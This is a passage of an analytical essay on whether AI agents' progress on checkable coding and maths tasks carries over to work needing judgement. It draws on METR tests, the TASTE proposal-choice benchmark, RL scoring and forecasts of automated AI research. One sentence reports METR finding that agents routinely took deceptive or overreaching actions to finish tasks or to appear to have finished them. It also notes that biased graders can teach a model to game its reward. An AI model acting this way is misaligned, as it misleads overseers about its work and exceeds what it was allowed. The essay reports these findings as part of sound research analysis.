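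The unused apps and the near-zero gain in old code support the pessimistic reading. The developers who turned down METR's $50 an hour rather than work without AI are evidence against it, at least for programming. People don't usually give up pay to keep a useless tool, although they may value AI as much for making the work more pleasant as for making it faster.

In software, the evidence suggests that agents are useful but held back by the stages after coding, rather than useless. Almost nobody has measured their effect on other office work, so either explanation could be right there.

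A good test would give agents to some companies or departments a year before others, in random order, and measure things that customers pay for, such as cases closed or sales per employee. If pull requests doubled but sales stayed flat for several years, even at firms that had reorganised, slow diffusion would be a weak explanation. Keeping some groups on the same model throughout would also help. If their results kept improving, the cause would have to be learning and reorganisation. If results improved only in groups that received newer models, the older agents had not been good enough.

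## Will gains on checkable tasks spread to work that needs judgement?

Newer models will help with most office work only if they get better at what it requires. So far they have improved fastest at checkable tasks, which a program can quickly mark right or wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly concern programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to mark.

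METR found a similar divide when it examined the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in looking for security flaws or making code run faster. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary.

### Why quick marking matters in training

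Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. In one common version, a model learns to fix a bug like this:

1. The model makes eight separate attempts at the same bug.
2. A program runs the tests on each attempt. Two pass and score 1, and six fail and score 0.
3. The training software subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each attempt's score. The passing attempts end up with 0.75 and the failing ones with −0.25.
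4. It adjusts the model so that the actions in the passing attempts become more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely.

If all eight attempts fail, they all score zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a large supply of tasks that the model solves some of the time, and a score they can trust. Programming has both, because software projects come with tests. Mathematics does too, because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or check a proof in Lean. Marking is also fast. At a minute per attempt, 100 computers can mark 100,000 attempts in about 17 hours.

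Now suppose a model has to choose a research direction, and testing each proposal costs $10,000. Scoring 100,000 proposals would cost a billion dollars. Many of the scores would also be wrong, since a good idea can fail because of a bug and a poor one can succeed by luck. And the developer would never learn what the rejected directions might have produced.

Training an agent to judge arguments is even harder, because often no later event shows who was right. A developer can pay experts to grade arguments, but experts are slow and disagree with one another.

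However, checkability doesn't fully explain the speed-up. Epoch AI saw no similar speed-up on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that a program also scores. Models work on these problems without external tools, a setup that Epoch AI suggests recent training hasn't focused on. If so, the gains didn't fully carry over even to a similar checkable task. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a speed-up.

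### What happened when METR tested judgement

METR's November 2026 update, which put the time horizon of the best models at about a working week, also included a few tasks that need judgement. Kinniment and colleagues wanted to know whether AI could take over AI research, which involves many decisions that no program can mark.

In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR to use in its research. METR staff scored the designs, and they are good judges because designing evaluations is their job. A weak design can look competent, with clear instructions and a working scoring program, but still measure something nobody needs to know.

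Press reports describe the result differently. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR staff considered none of the designs useful. Faisal reports that none was good enough for METR to use, which is a weaker claim, because a flawed design can still contain a useful idea. Both report that Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". These results are compatible if the bar is a minimum standard, because a research group has little use for a design that only just meets it. Most likely, the best model came close to acceptable work, but METR still had to design its own evaluations.

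In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Because a test like this has to treat somebody's opinion as the right answer, it can show that a model is worse than that person but not that the model is better.

An earlier METR test gives a clearer example of poor judgement. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tried had failed. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Choices like these can make a week of otherwise error-free work useless.

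The November results are weak evidence of a trend because, as Faisal notes, there are only a few judgement tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. According to Newsroom America, he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and he thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

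### Choosing the better research proposal

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton of Anthropic tested models' judgement by asking them to choose between two proposals for AI safety research, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time. The researchers estimate that people would agree with the labels about 77% of the time.

Guessing would give 50%, and the best model may not have done much better than that. It scored 60%, or about 55 correct choices out of 92, and guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time. It was also the best of several models, which makes a lucky score more likely. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between 60% and 77%.

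In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test used so few pairs that this is only weak evidence that judgement has become worse. But there is no sign that it improved either, even though OpenAI's models were solving famous problems in mathematics during the same period.

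### Why the gap may close

A developer could have another language model do the marking. Given a checklist, or two attempts to compare, a model can grade thousands of reports for far less than an expert would charge. How much the trained model learns then depends on how good the grader is. If a grader picks the better of two proposals with probability q, and its mistakes are random, the number of comparisons needed for a clear signal is proportional to:

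q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

By this formula, a grader that is right 60% of the time needs about ten times as many comparisons as one that is right 77% of the time. A company with enough computing power could run that many. But a grader's mistakes usually aren't random. If it scores long, confident proposals higher, more comparisons will only teach the model to write them. Models do seem prone to learning such habits. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to have done so.

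Graders do have some advantages over the models they mark. They can spend longer on a report than its author did, look up the sources and run the code. Developers could also make part of research judgement checkable by showing a model two old experiments without their results and rewarding it for predicting which one worked. That would train a skill close to the one TASTE tests. But it would reward the model for picking ideas that work, whether or not they are important, and published research leaves out many failed experiments.

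Longer training tasks may help more. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a set standard in as little time as possible. A program can time each run, but getting a good time means deciding which ideas to try and when to give up on them. Training agents on tasks like this would reward good research judgement without anyone having to define it.

Current models already do well at this. METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, and the model's strong performance on a budget version of the speedrun was one of the main reasons. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

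Long tasks make training expensive, because each attempt produces only one score. If an attempt takes an agent ten hours and one in a hundred succeeds, the developer pays for a thousand hours of running time per success. Longer training tasks would therefore hasten the slowdown that *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted from the rising cost of reinforcement learning.

Skills may also transfer without any special training. OpenAI's GDPval is graded by professionals rather than programs, and OpenAI's models more than doubled their share of wins and ties in about six months. METR's study of software maintainers also suggests this, because most of the improvement on SWE-bench Verified seems to have held up under the maintainers' stricter standard.

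These are good reasons to expect agents to get better at doing a task well, even where no program can check the result. But a GDPval task comes with instructions, and a bug fix starts from a problem that someone has already described. The agent doesn't have to decide what is worth doing in either case, and models did badly at that on TASTE and on METR's open-ended research task.

Optimists can also point out that gaps have closed before, sometimes later than expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked back on arguments that more reinforcement learning might have produced a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours about six months later. That was on checkable programming tasks, where reinforcement learning works best, so a similar forecast for judgement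 should probably allow for a longer delay.

### Why the gap may last

Slow feedback is a problem for people too. A scientist may finish only a few dozen projects in a career, yet many scientists develop good judgement by taking advice, watching colleagues and thinking about why something failed. If models can learn as much from as few examples, slow feedback won't hold them back for long. But reinforcement learning as developers now use it needs far more attempts, and a billion-dollar bill for 100,000 research proposals is a serious obstacle even for OpenAI or Google.

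Agents also have difficulty with work that depends on unwritten context. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are well defined and self-contained. Even the real software projects METR chose for its *Research Update* (2025) hardly raise this problem. Staff read every task description and were confident that none required private knowledge, because the projects' developers discuss everything in public. In most companies, much of what matters comes up in meetings or stays in somebody's head. An agent can't know that a client hates long reports if nobody has written it down.

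A company can partly fix this without a better model, by giving the agent access to messages and meeting notes and letting it ask questions. That takes time and raises the permission and privacy problems that already slow adoption. It also helps only with facts that someone could write down, whereas an experienced editor may be unable to explain why one opening is better than another.

Some tasks may have no agreed score. If experts disagree about which of two arguments is stronger, a developer has nothing reliable to train on, and it would be hard to tell whether a model had become better than the experts. On TASTE, a model with better taste than the people who wrote the labels would lose a point every time it correctly disagreed with them. This doesn't explain scores near 50%, but the gap could still appear in the scores after it had closed. Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks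 are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

Agents can become good at judgement even if it always lags behind their programming. If the lag stays at two years, their judgement will reach the same level two years later. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" METR's bar in a year would fit a steady lag, but the flat results on TASTE would not. Naam's comparison of forecasts with internal company data would not fit either, because the gap there roughly tripled after June, according to Faisal. But Naam used 80% time horizons, which are less reliable than 50% ones.

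The evidence that gains transfer is fairly strong when the agent has a clear assignment and weak when it has to choose its own. Better graders could change that, but the available ones do barely better than chance on TASTE.

### What the forecasts assume about transfer

Forecasters generally agree that agents can't yet do AI research on their own, but they disagree about how long this will remain true. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) answers no, based on early results from InnovationEval, an Epoch AI test.

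The table compares three forecasts from November 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Dwarkesh Patel explained his change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. The researcher Ege Erdil gave his estimates in a debate on Patel's podcast, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

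| Forecaster | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | AI better than or equal to experts more widely |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Likely in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down | 35–65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Within a couple of years | Matches the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | – | About a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |

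An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves itself faster and faster.

The AI Futures Project had sharply brought forward its forecast for AI that could replace the best researchers. Previously, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one lab, presumably METR's finding about Anthropic, which came out five days earlier. But METR estimated how fast models are improving on well-specified tasks. For AI to replace the best researchers, the speed-up would have to continue when the work left for people is mostly judgement, or judgement would have to matter less than researchers think. The group published its forecast ten days before METR released the results of its judgement tasks.

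Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, relies on the same premise but labels it clearly. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated a different trend, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays his estimate that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) The estimate assumes that the last tenth of research is about as easy to hand over as the first. If Anthropic handed over the most checkable work first, the trend will flatten. Mowshowitz finds the forecast alarming and credible, but accepts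 that the estimates could be wrong or that AI research could hit a bottleneck. METR saw no such bottleneck at Anthropic, though the company redacted the analysis of several possible ones.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two predictions that are easy to run together. One is that AI will soon automate AI research, and the other is that progress will then keep accelerating. Davidson became much more confident of the first but only moderately more confident of the second, which depends on a loop:

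1. Models score higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
2. Better models do more and better research work.
3. More research work adds up to more total progress in research, unless a shortage of computing power for experiments holds it back.
4. That progress produces models with still higher scores.

Transfer matters in the step from benchmark scores to research work. Davidson thinks this step is much stronger than he had believed, because AI seems to have contributed a lot of research work recently. He is less sure about the objection that a shortage of computing power will hold back progress. A twofold speed-up without extra growth in computing power rules out the strongest versions of this objection, but a shortage could still appear later.

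A shortage of computing power would also make judgement more important. A lab that can run only ten of a hundred proposed experiments needs an agent that picks the right ten, which is roughly what TASTE measures. Agents that remain poor at this will still be useful for running experiments, but the loop will be weaker. Even without a loop that keeps accelerating, Davidson expects automated research to make AI progress two to three times as fast.

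Dwarkesh Patel had earlier thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind, so this forecast depends on AI research being similar enough to mathematics. The two are partly similar, because researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, much as the program Lean can check a proof. But a large training run is expensive and takes weeks, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Matching the best experts in every field by 2030 would be harder still, because no program can check the decisions of a judge or a chief executive the way Lean checks a proof.

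Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and full automation includes even the kinds of work that take longest to automate. Erdil assumes that AI skills will spread slowly and unevenly enough for some of that work to take more than a decade. Agents could still do most checkable work by 2028, so Erdil and Patel disagree less than their dates suggest. They disagree about the next few years, although even Erdil gives fast and general progress a one-in-five chance.

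METR and Anthropic could test these premises before most of the forecast dates arrive. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, models should start to design evaluations that METR adopts and choose between research proposals at least as well as people do. If the latest doubling time holds, by the end of 2027 agents will be finishing checkable tasks that take a person at least three months. If they still do no better than guessing on TASTE by then, the forecasts based on checkable work will have been wrong about research.
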